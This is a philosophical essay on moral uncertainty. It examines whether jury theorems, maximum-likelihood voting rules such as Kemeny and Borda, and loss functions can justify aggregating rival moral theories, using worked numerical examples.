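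The first problem with comparing theories to jurors is competence. A juror's vote is evidence because it depends, however imperfectly, on what the defendant did. If her competence, or chance of voting correctly, is 0.6 whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, then her "guilty" vote is informative because she is one and a half times as likely to cast it when he is guilty as when he is innocent.

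Utilitarianism, by contrast, requires Alice to buy the bed nets because of the theory's content and the nets' effects, and it would require this whether or not it were true. So if Alice already knows what the theory implies, its verdict is equally likely whether or not buying the nets is right, and the ratio is 1. Buying the nets would be right if utilitarianism were true, but the verdict gives her no further reason to think that it is right.

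If she hasn't worked out what a theory implies, its verdict can surprise her, but the surprise often counts against the theory. Someone who discovers that her favourite theory requires framing an innocent man usually loses confidence in the theory, and may not become any more confident that framing him is right. This is like judging a juror's reliability by their vote in a case where one already has a strong opinion about the verdict.

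### Theories that exclude one another

Independence fails even more plainly, because two rival moral theories can't both be true, whereas two jurors can both be right. If someone has credence 0.4 in one theory and 0.3 in a rival, independence would require a 0.12 chance that both are true, but the chance is zero.

A false theory can still give the right verdict, so the fact that only one theory is true doesn't mean that only one verdict is right. Consider a person with credence in three theories and a choice between two options:

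| Theory | Credence | Right option |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | A |
| Second | 0.3 | B |
| Third | 0.3 | B |

If the second theory is true, B is right, so the third theory, which also recommends B, gives the right verdict even though it is false. Unlike independent jurors, the second and third theories therefore give right verdicts in exactly the same circumstances, and the first gives the right verdict only when they don't.

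The probability that B is right follows from the ordinary rule for adding up exclusive possibilities:

P(B is right) = c(T₁) × 0 + c(T₂) × 1 + c(T₃) × 1 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6

The probability that B is right is exactly 0.6. Each verdict for B has a 0.6 chance of being right, and the verdict for A has a 0.4 chance. The formula for jurors would treat these verdicts as independent testimony and give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 to 1 in favour of B, or a probability of about 0.77. This is too high because it counts the same possibilities more than once.

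Using the credences themselves as the theories' competences would be worse. All three are below one half, so the logarithmic weights would be negative and each theory would count against the option it favours. Two theories favour B and one favours A, so A would win, with an apparent probability of 0.78.

The contrast with a jury is clearest when the number of voters grows. Suppose the person divides her three theories into twenty variants, each with credence 0.05. Eight favour A and twelve favour B, so the probability that B is right is still 12 × 0.05 = 0.6. If a jury grew from three members to twenty-one, each with a competence of 0.6, the probability of a correct majority would rise from 0.65 to 0.83. The jury improves because new jurors bring new evidence, whereas the new variants only divide up the evidence the person already had.

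Likewise, if Julia divided her theories into a thousand versions, each with the same verdict as the theory it came from, conviction would still have only a 35 per cent chance of being right.

Jurors and theories should also be weighted differently. Jurors should have logarithmic weights because their votes are independent pieces of evidence, whose likelihoods multiply. Theories should have weights equal to their credences, since they are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add. Lahno argues that majority rule among people resembles averaging their opinions, and that averaging is not always the best way to find the truth. Averaging isn't a problem among theories, because the credence-weighted sum is the probability itself and not an estimate of it.

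This does give a morally uncertain person a good epistemic reason to follow the weighted majority when she has only two options. If each theory on her list favours exactly one of them, the option favoured by the theories with more total credence is more likely to be right. But she can see this by adding up her credences, without using a jury theorem or thinking of her theories as voters. With three or more options, the same addition leads to My Favourite Option rather than the Borda rule.

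Nor does the addition make her decision any more reliable than her credences, or take account of how much is at stake.

### Theories as rough guides

A defender of the comparison could drop the assumption that one theory on the list is true. Many people suspect that every moral theory proposed so far is false, but that several are right about most ordinary cases. Meteorologists treat their models similarly. No model describes the atmosphere exactly, but several can forecast rain correctly, and a forecast they agree on is often more reliable than one from any single model.

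On this view, the theories no longer exclude one another in the troublesome way, since any number of false theories can be right about the same case. A theory's verdict on a new case can also be informative, because the theory has been right about other cases. Suppose three theories are each right in 80 per cent of two-option cases, and their errors are independent. If all three favour the same option, the odds that it is right are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. The jury theorem would then apply, but to a different proposal, in which each theory's weight depends on how often it is right rather than on the person's credence that it is true.

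The weak point is the assumption that the theories' errors are independent. Philosophers construct moral theories to fit shared judgments about cases, such as that it is wrong to torture people for fun or to frame the innocent. If some of those judgments are mistaken, the theories that fit them will share the mistake. In the extreme case where the three theories always err together, their agreement provides no more evidence than the verdict of one, and the odds are 4 to 1.

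It is also hard to know how often a theory is right without relying on the same judgments. Baharad and colleagues estimate voters' competence when nobody knows the correct answers. Their method starts with a guess about each voter's competence and uses these guesses to calculate how probable each answer is on every past question. It then re-estimates each voter's competence from how often she gave probable answers, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. In simulations with enough past votes, decisions based on these estimates were almost always correct, even when a simple majority was right only about 70 per cent of the time.

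One could apply the method to moral theories by listing their verdicts on a few hundred cases, but it assumes that voters agree because they are accurate. If the list contained ten versions of utilitarianism that always agreed on these cases, and three unrelated rivals, the ten would form the majority every time. The method starts from each theory's rate of agreement with the majority, so it would rate all ten as perfectly reliable. Someone would have to remove the duplicates first, which requires knowing how far the theories share errors.

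### The people who hold the theories

Adherents of moral theories are better candidates for jurors than the theories themselves. A philosopher who reads the arguments and becomes a Kantian might have become a utilitarian if the arguments had been different. Her belief can therefore be evidence about which theory is true, in a way that the content of Kant's ethics can't.

Some people already use philosophers' opinions like this. The blog post *Majoritarian Philosophy* compares its writer's opinions on thirty topics with those of professional philosophers. The writer was strongly tempted to disagree with the professionals on only two, one of which was whether there are objective moral facts. Because the professionals favoured moral realism, the writer felt some pressure to reconsider.

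Counting philosophers' votes helps to decide how much credence each theory should have. It comes before any vote among theories, because MacAskill and colleagues take the credences as given. This step is easy to miss because a theory's share of supporters and a person's credence in it are both numbers between 0 and 1, but the two can be very different if we treat the supporters as jurors.

Suppose 100 philosophers choose among the three theories from the earlier example. Forty choose the first, which favours option A, and thirty choose each of the others, which favour B. Suppose also that the three theories seemed equally likely before the survey, and that each philosopher independently had a 0.4 chance of choosing the true theory and a 0.3 chance of choosing each false one. This result is then (0.4/0.3)¹⁰, or about 18, times as likely if the first theory is true as if either of the others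 is. Credence in the first theory should therefore be about 0.9, so A is probably right. Someone who instead used the survey shares as her credences would conclude that B is right with probability 0.6.

The answer changes again if the philosophers are better at judging options than theories. Suppose they vote directly on A and B, sixty of them choose B, and each has a 0.6 chance of being correct. The odds in favour of B are then 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar choice for committees, between voting on the premises of an argument and voting on its conclusion. Roughly, a group should vote on whatever its members judge well. So anyone who wants to learn from moral philosophers has to decide whether those philosophers know more about general theories or about particular cases.

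Hawthorne has odds like these in mind in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, where his Convincing Majorities Theorem shows how far the size of a majority should persuade the people who lost. But hardly anyone would become 99.9 per cent confident about a moral question because philosophers had divided 60 to 40 on it. The most likely explanation is that we don't believe philosophers meet the theorem's assumptions.

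### Shared mistakes

John Rawls objected that citizens who discuss politics don't form independent opinions. Hawthorne replies that public debate is compatible with the independence that matters, as long as each voter then follows her own judgment rather than a faction's. Smith makes a similar point about philosophers in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (2024). If 99 people believe something only because the hundredth does, their agreement is no more evidence than one person's opinion. But philosophers who read each other's work usually assess the arguments for themselves, so Smith thinks their opinions may be independent enough.

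Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, find that discussion usually improves a majority's judgment, partly because it makes the group less likely to count the same widely held evidence many times. They also find exceptions in which discussion makes this overcounting worse.

Yet people can make the same mistakes without speaking to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a secret ballot prevents voters from copying each other but doesn't remove the causes that affect them all, such as a misleading witness whom every juror heard. Suppose a jury's shared evidence is sound 80 per cent of the time and misleading the other 20 per cent. Each juror is right with probability 0.7 when the evidence is sound and 0.3 when it is misleading. Each juror's overall probability of being right is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, which seems to satisfy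 Condorcet's assumption. But a very large jury will almost always be right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so its majority will be right about 80 per cent of the time, and adding more jurors can't raise that above 80 per cent.

One can try to restore independence by treating the sound and misleading cases separately, since jurors' errors may be unrelated within each kind of case. But the competence assumption then fails in the misleading cases, where each juror is usually wrong. The encyclopedia describes this as a basic tension between the two assumptions and concludes that even enormous groups are fallible. Larger groups can still be more reliable than smaller ones.

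Moral opinion probably has many shared causes of this kind. In a society that practised slavery, people who had grown up with it and benefited from it could each think carefully about whether it was permissible and still reach the same wrong answer. Consulting more of these people would not have helped much.

Conformity adds to the problem when people state their moral opinions in public. Hill and Garner argue in *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that even a large majority of people who are signalling their virtue provides little evidence, because studies show that people are very conformist in such settings. This objection is weaker for anonymous surveys, although people may have formed their opinions under the same pressure.

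### Moral competence

It is harder to tell whether people answer moral questions better than chance. Smith doubts that we have good reason to think philosophers do, at least on many philosophical questions. The main evidence concerns *myside bias*, the tendency to look for and assess evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In a 1979 experiment, Lord and colleagues showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each group found the study that favoured its own side more convincing. Later research has found that intelligent people are as prone to this bias as anyone else. Smith concludes that agreement among philosophers often gives us no reason to accept what they agree on.

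Myside bias protects whatever opinion a person started with, true or false, so its effect on competence depends on where the starting opinions came from. If most people begin with roughly accurate moral views, a biased group could still be right more often than not. The bias therefore doesn't show that philosophers do worse than chance, and Smith doesn't claim that it does. It does weaken one natural argument for trusting philosophers, that years of studying the arguments must have corrected their early mistakes.

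Schamberger (2023) argues in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* that jury theorems fail to support democracy on any of three accounts of what makes a political decision morally correct.

The first account is moral realism, the view that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks. If legislators satisfied Condorcet's assumptions, democratic parliaments would almost always find the correct answer, so they would almost always agree. But some have legalized same-sex marriage and euthanasia while others have refused. On the other two accounts, a decision is correct if it follows from the community's prevailing norms, or if it is correct from the majority's point of view. Legislators could probably learn what those norms and opinions are. But many of them vote according to conscience, party loyalty or their idea of the national interest, so their votes aren't attempts to identify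 the community's norms or the majority's opinion.

A realist could reply that different laws are right for different countries. Schamberger grants that circumstances matter, but doubts that they explain most of the disagreement. He imagines members of the British parliament and the American Congress swapping seats after living in each other's countries for some time. He expects both groups would make sweeping changes, even though neither country's circumstances had changed. A realist could also reply that democracies are young and may converge in time. Schamberger answers that economic policy swings back and forth when governments change, and that countries sometimes converge on policies that are probably wrong.

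His argument is strong against the claim that parliaments are nearly infallible. If two parliaments each had a 99 per cent chance of being right about a question with two answers, and their errors were independent, they would disagree only about 2 per cent of the time. The argument is weaker against more modest claims, because if each had a 70 per cent chance instead, they would disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of the time. Parliaments could therefore disagree widely and still do noticeably better than chance, which is roughly how they would perform if legislators were fairly competent but shared many errors.

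Mixed motives are mostly not a problem when philosophers answer a survey, since they have little reason to report anything except what they believe. But they still disagree, and their disagreement doesn't show how competent they are. We would expect a 60–40 split in favour of B if B is right and each philosopher has a 0.6 chance of being correct, but also if A is right and each has a 0.4 chance.

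We can't easily find out which of these is true by examining philosophers' training or methods. *Does This Democracy Work?* (2025) argues that assessing how well a democratic procedure and its inputs track truths about justice is as hard as assessing the decisions themselves. David Estlund thinks that democracy's authority depends partly on its tendency to make good decisions, but he also refuses to rest this on Condorcet's theorem. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he writes that the attempt faces "fatal obstacles".

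A person can still learn something from a survey if she has some confidence in the people who answered it. Suppose she thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that each philosopher's competence is 0.6 and a 25 per cent chance that it is 0.4, and she initially favours neither A nor B. After a 60–40 vote for B, her credence in B should be almost exactly 0.75. If she thought the two levels of competence equally likely, it should stay at 0.5. A survey of ten thousand philosophers with the same split would not move her any further in either case.

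## Voting rules as estimates of a correct ranking

Condorcet also considered elections with more than two options. According to *Condorcet's theory of voting* (1990), he believed that the options have an objectively correct order, from best to worst for society, and that voters sometimes misperceive it. A voting rule should therefore select the order that would make the ballots actually cast most probable. Statisticians call this method *maximum likelihood estimation*.

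This kind of defence could be more useful to Julia than a jury theorem, because it uses whole rankings and might determine which voting rule she should adopt.

### Working back from the ballots

Suppose five doctors rank three treatments. Three report A>B>C and two report B>C>A. Condorcet assumed that each voter compares the options two at a time and gets each comparison right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half. He also assumed that every comparison is independent of the others. Let *p* be 0.6.

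If the correct ranking is A>B>C, each of the three doctors who reported it made three correct comparisons, which has a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216. Each of the other two correctly ranked B above C but wrongly ranked both above A, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096. The probability of all five ballots is therefore 0.216³ × 0.096², or about 0.000093.

If the correct ranking is B>A>C instead, every doctor made two correct comparisons and one mistake. Each ballot has a probability of 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.144, and all five have a probability of 0.144⁵, or about 0.000062. The probabilities of the five ballots under the two rankings are both tiny because any particular set of ballots is improbable, but only their ratio matters.

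For any candidate ranking, the calculation comes down to counting the comparisons on the ballots that match it:

likelihood = p^(agreements) × (1 − p)^(disagreements)

Each extra agreement multiplies the likelihood by p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 here. The last column of the table assumes that all six rankings were equally probable before the doctors reported.

| Candidate ranking | Agreements | Disagreements | Probability given the ballots |
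|---|---|---|---|
| A>B>C | 11 | 4 | 41.9% |
| B>A>C | 10 | 5 | 27.9% |
| B>C>A | 9 | 6 | 18.6% |
| A>C>B | 6 | 9 | 5.5% |
| C>A>B | 5 | 10 | 3.7% |
| C>B>A | 4 | 11 | 2.4% |

For any value of *p* above one half, the most likely ranking is the one with the fewest disagreements. The *Kemeny rule*, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, selects this ranking. According to Conitzer and Sandholm's *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2012), Condorcet solved the problem for two and three options, and two centuries later Peyton Young solved it for any number of options and arrived at Kemeny's rule.

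In Condorcet's model, a doctor who makes three independent comparisons may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which isn't a ranking. With *p* at 0.6, cycles like this would occur 24 per cent of the time. Discarding these ballots doesn't change the estimate, because it raises the probability of every remaining ballot by the same factor whichever ranking is correct.

### The best ranking and the best option

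Someone who has to choose a single treatment may care only about which one is best. The treatment at the top of the most likely ranking isn't always the one most likely to be best, because several less likely rankings may share a different first choice.

In the doctors' case, A is best on two of the six rankings, and their probabilities add up to 47.4 per cent. The two rankings with B on top add up to 46.5 per cent. If *p* were 0.55 instead of 0.6, A>B>C would still be the most likely ranking, but B would be the option most likely to be best, at 43.8 per cent to A's 40.2 per cent. B also wins under the Borda rule, with 7 points to A's 6.

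Young proved that, in general, the option most likely to be best is the Borda winner when *p* is close to one half. This is because each extra agreement then adds almost the same small amount to a ranking's likelihood, so we can compare options by the average number of agreements across the rankings that put them first. This average is (11 + 6)/2 = 8.5 for A and (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5 for B. Each average is the option's Borda score plus 2.5, because the two rankings match, on average, half of the five ballots on the order of the other two options. When *p* is larger, likelihoods grow much faster than the number of agreements, and the single best-fitting ranking matters more.

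Alice's two views had the same pattern as these ballots, and the Borda rule selected four nets because of the wasteful option of buying three. The doctors' case suggests a defence of this apparent defect. All five doctors rank B above C, but two rank A below C, so the comparisons with C are evidence that B is the best treatment.

This defence doesn't help Alice, though. The demanding view ranks both nets options above the dinner for the same reason, that strangers have strong claims on her. If that is a mistake, both comparisons are mistaken, so the comparison with three nets gives her no extra evidence about the comparison with four.

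The Kemeny rule would send her to the restaurant, with or without the wasteful option. Young shows in *Optimal Group Decisions* that a slightly weakened version of Arrow's independence condition characterizes the rule. Roughly, options next to each other in the final ranking must keep their order if the others are removed. An option that finishes last, as three nets would, therefore can't affect which option wins. But the Kemeny rule is a Condorcet method, so the objection from Updating Consistency applies to it too.

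### A noise model for almost every rule

The Kemeny rule gives the most likely ranking only if voters make the kind of mistakes that Condorcet described. Statisticians call such a description of errors a *noise model*, and different noise models usually lead to different rules. Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, describes a noise model that Young used in 1986. Each voter compares the truly best option with any other correctly with probability *p*, but has only a 50% chance of being right when she compares two inferior options. Under this model, for any *p* above one half, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be best. If *p* is 0.6, the five doctors' ballots are 1.5 times as likely if B is best as if A is, whereas Condorcet's model slightly favours A.

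Conitzer and Sandholm asked which common voting rules have their own noise model, assuming that voters' errors are independent and follow the same pattern. They found one for every *scoring rule*, which awards a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. In their model, the probability that a voter puts the best option in a given place is proportional to 2 raised to the number of points for that place. To find the most likely answer, one multiplies these probabilities, which adds the points because they are exponents.

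With three options, the Borda rule is the right way to estimate the best one if voters put it first, second or third with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1. For plurality rule, which counts only first places, the ratio is 2:1:1. This gives a possible reason for the Borda rule's even spacing, which otherwise seems arbitrary for theories that only rank options. The spacing is right if the best option is half as likely to appear at each place on the ballot as at the place above, or if the probability falls by any other constant factor. But nobody has shown that moral theories' errors follow this pattern.

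Some rules have no such noise model. If two independent bodies of evidence each make the same answer the most likely, that answer must still be the most likely when we combine them. The Simpson–Kramer method, which selected Jane's military options, fails this test. In one of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, two groups of voters each produce the ranking a>b>c>d, because the worst defeats of a, b, c and d are by 6, 8, 10 and 12 votes respectively. When the groups vote together, many of the defeats cancel out, c has the smallest worst defeat, and the ranking becomes c>a>d>b. Bucklin, Copeland and ranked pairs also fail the test.

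Pivato shows that a voting rule is a maximum likelihood estimator for independent voters exactly when it is a scoring rule and meets a technical condition of balance between outcomes. "Scoring rule" here has a broad sense, in which ballots can award points to any kind of outcome. Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, prove a similar result for rules that treat all options alike and produce whole rankings. The Kemeny rule qualifies because each ballot gives a possible ranking one point for every pair of options that both put in the same order.

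These results make it fairly easy to call a voting rule an estimate of the truth. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that if voters' errors needn't be independent, any rule can be called one, because a noise model can give zero probability to every set of ballots on which the rule would be wrong. Pivato stresses that a noise model can exist without being plausible.

The form of a rule also doesn't show what it is for. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a voting rule maximizes the voters' total utility, for some way of assigning utilities, exactly when it is a maximum likelihood estimator for some noise model. The points on a Borda ballot could measure how much a voter would enjoy each outcome, or they could be logarithms of probabilities. So showing that the Borda rule can be read as an estimator isn't enough to defend using it for moral theories,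 because the noise model also has to fit the theories.

### Counting the evidence twice

Suppose Julia is sure that exactly one of her three theories is correct. The correct theory's ranking then contains no errors. The other two rankings may contain several, but these errors aren't random. As in the comparison with jurors, a theory's verdicts are the same whether or not it is true, so Julia can't learn anything from maximum likelihood estimation.

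However, her credences already give the probability that each ranking is correct: 35 per cent for the utilitarian ranking, 34 per cent for the common-sense ranking (retrial, acquittal, conviction) and 31 per cent for the deontological ranking.

Suppose she applies Condorcet's model anyway and treats each percentage point of credence as a voter who is right about each comparison with probability 0.6. The common-sense ranking agrees with 199 of the voters' 300 comparisons. The next best ranking, which puts the retrial first and acquittal last, agrees with 169. The common-sense ranking is therefore 1.5³⁰, or about 190,000, times as likely as its closest rival. If she started with all six rankings equally probable, she should now be more than 99.999 per cent sure of the common-sense ranking, even though her own credences give it 34 per cent.

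Her credences should already reflect everything she knows that bears on the three theories, including the arguments for them and her intuitions about cases. If she turns the credences into ballots and then treats the ballots as new evidence, she counts all of this twice. Some critics reject maximizing expected choiceworthiness because it could require people in rich countries to give away much of their income. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this objection also double-counts, because the demands of a moral view are already relevant to how much credence it deserves.

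The size of the imaginary electorate is also arbitrary, because a 35 per cent credence in utilitarianism has no sample size, as a survey result would. If Julia's credences were shares of one ballot instead of a hundred ballots, the same calculation would give the common-sense ranking a probability of about 20 per cent.

Julia's credences alone make the utilitarian ranking the most likely to be correct and conviction the option most likely to be best. The Kemeny and Borda rules both select the retrial, so if exactly one theory is correct, these rules need a different defence, such as one based on how bad different mistakes would be.

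### Theories as partial guides to the truth

The double-counting argument depends on one of the theories being exactly right, an assumption many philosophers would reject. In *On What Matters*, Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and consequentialism converge, and he compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. One could draw from this the more modest idea that each existing theory captures part of a moral truth that none of them states fully.

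Moral theories would then resemble search engines, an example Conitzer and colleagues use. Several engines rank the same web pages for the same query. Some pages really are more relevant than others, but no engine can measure relevance directly, so each ranking is a noisy estimate. Combining the rankings makes sense even if we know that none is perfect.

Condorcet's model fits only if each theory gets more than half of its comparisons right and its errors are independent of the other theories' errors. Shared intuitions make this independence doubtful. The same doubt applies to Parfit's convergence, because he reached it partly by revising the theories, and theories that one person has revised to fit the same considerations are likely to share that person's mistakes.

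For whole rankings, the model also requires a theory's errors on different pairs of options to be independent, but theories tend to err systematically. If utilitarianism is wrong to ignore rights, it may misrank every pair in which one option violates a right, but rank most other pairs correctly. In Julia's case, it ranks conviction above both alternatives, and a single mistake about punishing the innocent would explain both comparisons. Pivato observes that a voter's errors can't be strictly independent either, because a ranking has to be consistent, but he still considers the model simple and plausible for people. It is much less plausible for theories, because their comparisons follow from a few principles.

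Comparisons also differ in difficulty. Almost any theory ranks murder below a white lie, but theories may do little better than chance when the correct ranking puts two options close together. Conitzer and Sandholm mention an extension of Condorcet's model in which *p* rises with the distance between two options in the correct ranking. This extension would be more realistic for moral theories, but the resulting voting rule may differ from Kemeny's.

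It is also unclear what role credence would play. Credence in a theory is normally the probability that it is true. If Julia is certain that all three theories are false, her credence in each should be zero, and a credence-weighted vote gives none of them any influence. She needs an estimate of each theory's accuracy instead. Suppose the utilitarian theory is right about 90 per cent of comparisons, the other two are right about 60 per cent, and all their errors are independent. If the six rankings were equally probable to begin with, the probability that conviction is the best option is about 76 per cent, even if she is certain that utilitarianism is false.

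Unlike credences, the theories' accuracies need not add up to 1, since three theories can each be right 90 per cent of the time. If utilitarianism is split into two nearly identical versions, they share its credence, but each is about as accurate as the original. Splitting the theory therefore doubles its weight unless Julia corrects for the errors that the versions share.

Reinterpreting her credence in a theory as the probability that it is closer to the truth than its rivals wouldn't tell her how much to trust its rankings. Two theories could each have a 50 per cent chance of being closest to the truth whether both theories' rankings were right 90 per cent of the time or only 55 per cent.

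Credence keeps its ordinary meaning if Julia is unsure whether any of her theories is exactly true. She can then divide her confidence between two possibilities. If one of the three is true, her credences of 35, 34 and 31 per cent apply. If all three are only partial guides, she can use Condorcet's model and give each theory one ballot. Under this model, if *p* is 0.6 and all six rankings are equally probable at the start, there is a 47 per cent probability that the retrial is best, 32 per cent that acquittal is, and 21 per cent that conviction is.

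Conviction is only one percentage point more likely than the retrial to be the best option if one of the theories is true, while the retrial is 26 points more likely than conviction if they are all partial guides. So if Julia thinks there is at least a 4 per cent chance that they are only guides, the retrial is the option most likely to be best. This is an epistemic argument for the retrial, and it doesn't count any evidence twice.

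The argument is weaker if the theories share errors. Common-sense morality and the deontological theory may both rank conviction last because of the same intuition about punishing the innocent. If we count their rankings as one piece of evidence against conviction, then when the theories are only guides, the retrial's probability of being best falls to 40 per cent and that of conviction rises to 33 per cent. Julia would then need to think there was about a 13 per cent chance that none of her theories is exactly true, which still seems modest.

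## Choosing a rule by the cost of moral error

A good decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on what is probably true. A doctor who thinks a lump is probably harmless may still remove it, because leaving a cancer in place is a much worse mistake than removing a harmless lump. Statisticians use a *loss function* to represent how bad each mistake would be, and choose the decision with the lowest expected loss.

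Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, apply this method to elections. They treat ballots as evidence about a correct ranking, calculate how probable each ranking is given that evidence, and then minimize expected loss. A morally uncertain person can start at the last step. If exactly one of her theories is true, her credences already give the probability of each ranking, so

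expected loss of a decision = c(T₁) × L(T₁) + c(T₂) × L(T₂) + …

Here L(T₁) is how bad the decision would be if the first theory were true. This calculation doesn't involve voting, but it can produce several familiar voting rules.

### Four ways to count a mistake

When Alice noticed that she could buy three bed nets and throw away the rest of the money, she had three options, which were the dinner (A), four nets (B) and three nets (C). She had 60 per cent credence in a theory that ranks them A>B>C and 40 per cent in a theory that ranks them B>C>A.

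If she loses 1 whenever she fails to choose the best option, the expected loss of an option x is 1 − P(x is best). This is lowest for the option most likely to be best, so she should follow My Favourite Option.

If she has to produce a whole ranking, her loss might instead be 1 for each pair of options she puts in the wrong order. When her ranking puts x above y, that pair adds P(y is better than x) to the expected loss. The sum over all pairs is the credence-weighted number of disagreements between her ranking and her theories' rankings. The Kemeny rule minimizes this number, so it can be justified without Condorcet's assumptions about how voters make mistakes.

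The Borda rule follows if a decision-maker loses 1 point for each option that is better than her choice on the true theory. If her choice ranks r-th out of n options on that theory, her loss is r − 1 and the choice's Borda score is n − r. These always add up to n − 1, so the option with the lowest expected loss has the highest credence-weighted Borda score.

A stricter loss function gives a version of My Favourite Theory. If the decision-maker loses 1 unless her whole ranking is correct, she should add up the credences of theories that rank the options the same way, then adopt the ranking with the highest total.

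| She loses 1 … | Rule | Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|
| unless the whole ranking is correct | My Favourite Theory, with like rankings pooled | Dinner |
| unless the chosen option is best | My Favourite Option | Dinner |
| for each pair in the wrong order | Kemeny rule | Dinner |
| for each option better than the chosen one | Borda rule | Four nets |

The dinner has a 60 per cent chance of being best, and the same chance of being better than four nets. The ranking that puts the dinner first and three nets last has an expected 0.8 pairs in the wrong order, fewer than any other ranking. But the Borda rule selects four nets, because their average place is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, while the dinner's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8.

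We can express the disagreement as a single number, k, by setting the loss at 0 for choosing the best option, 1 for the second best and k for the worst. The dinner then has an expected loss of 0.4k and four nets have 0.6, so Alice should buy the nets if k is more than 1.5. My Favourite Option sets k at 1 and the Borda rule sets it at 2. Two people with the same credences could therefore make different choices because they disagree about how much worse it is to choose the worst option than the second best.

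Someone who needs a whole ranking can measure distance in rank in more than one way. *Random Forest for Label Ranking* (2016) mentions two distances named after Charles Spearman. One adds up the squared differences between each option's place in two rankings, and the other adds up the absolute differences. Minimizing the expected sum of squared differences gives the Borda order. For each option, the expected squared difference is a fixed variance plus the squared gap between the place Alice gives it and its average place, so she should order the options by average place. With absolute differences, the best ranking in Alice's case puts the dinner first. Its expected distance is 1.6, compared with 2 for the Borda order.

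Programmers who build systems to rank search results face the same choice without an electorate. *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* (2020) describes choosing a loss function for rankings as intrinsically linked to choosing a voting system, and reports that counting misordered pairs is the current standard in machine learning. *A Structured Prediction Approach for Label Ranking* (2018) also considers the Hamming distance, which counts how many items are in the wrong place, regardless of how far off they are.

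### What getting it right supports

Someone who only wants to do what is right according to the true moral theory has a loss of 0 when she succeeds and 1 when she fails, so she should follow My Favourite Option. Pivato makes the same point about estimating any unknown fact. If a correct answer has a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, the most probable answer has the highest expected utility.

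Aiming at the truth, taken literally, therefore doesn't support the Borda rule. If one of Julia's three theories is true, aiming at the truth supports convicting Smith. If her theories are only partial guides, the retrial may be more likely to be right, but she would still be choosing the option most likely to be best, using different probabilities.

Julia will deliver only one verdict, so it makes no difference how she orders the other options. A defender of voting could reply that the truth includes the whole ranking. Someone who wants as many correct comparisons as possible should use the Kemeny rule, which selects the retrial. That aim would make sense if Julia had to write down a ranking now and later found that only two of the options, picked at random, were available. Her chance of choosing the worse one would then be the share of pairs she had misordered.

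Azari Soufiani and colleagues find that the voting rules they derive for choosing the option most likely to be best can reject an option that more than half of the voters rank first. This happened with the five doctors' ballots when each comparison had only a 55 per cent chance of being right. It can't happen when credences supply the probabilities directly, because if theories with more than half of the total credence rank an option first, that option is more than 50 per cent likely to be best.

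MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless reject My Favourite Option, even for theories that only rank options, because it ignores everything below first place.

This objection depends on some wrong choices being worse than others, since otherwise places below first would not matter. In Julia's case, the difference can be very small. Conviction has an expected loss of 0.65k and the retrial 0.66, so the retrial has the lower expected loss if k is more than about 1.02. The case is therefore a strong argument against treating all mistakes alike, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how much worse the worst mistake is.

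MacAskill and colleagues also argue from general conditions that a voting rule should meet. Among the commonly discussed rules, only scoring rules satisfy Updating Consistency. These include My Favourite Option, which they suggest excluding by requiring each place in a ranking to score strictly more than the place below it. They say this would come close to singling out the Borda rule.

The requirement allows any k above 1, which doesn't settle what Alice should do. She should go to the restaurant if k is 1.1 and buy the nets if k is 10.

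### Cancellation and caution

They arrive at the Borda rule by adding a condition called *Cancellation*. If a person thinks that, in every pair of options, each is as likely to be better as the other, Cancellation requires all her options to be equally appropriate.

Suppose someone has 50 per cent credence in a theory that ranks A>B>C and 50 per cent in one that ranks C>B>A. Their credence is evenly split on every pair of options, so under Cancellation all three tie. With the same losses as before, A and C each have an expected loss of 0.5k, and B has one of 1. These are equal only if k is 2, so with three options Cancellation requires the Borda rule's even spacing. Young proved in 1974 that the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that satisfies the voting version of Cancellation for any number of options.

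A cautious person might think the options shouldn't tie and prefer B, because it is the only one certain not to be the worst. My Favourite Option instead ranks A and C above B, because each has an even chance of being best and B has none.

MacAskill and colleagues describe the preference for B as the ordinal equivalent of risk aversion. They think a person should be risk-neutral when she can maximize expected choiceworthiness, and conclude that she should surely also be risk-neutral when she has only rankings.

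This answer seems too quick. Being risk-neutral means weighting amounts by their probabilities, but it doesn't determine those amounts. Susan's choice involving the chimpanzee had the same pattern of rankings, with one option second best on both views. She should choose that option even if she is risk-neutral, because it is only slightly wrong while each alternative might be extremely wrong. If it were almost as wrong as the worst option on each view, risk neutrality would favour one of the other options. A risk-neutral person can therefore accept any value of k, including values that break the tie.

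In *Impartial Ordinalism*, Nehring (2023) considers a single decision-maker whose only information is the probabilities of various rankings, and gives moral uncertainty as an application. He argues that such a person has no basis for defining risk aversion. If he is right, a preference for B can't count as risk-averse. But indifference among the three options can't count as risk-neutral either, so the analogy with expected choiceworthiness doesn't support Cancellation.

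A better argument for even spacing assumes that each theory does have amounts of choiceworthiness, but that the person has no idea what they are. If she has no reason to expect one step to be larger than another, either within a ranking or between theories, she should expect every step to be the same size on average. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness then gives the same result as the Borda rule.

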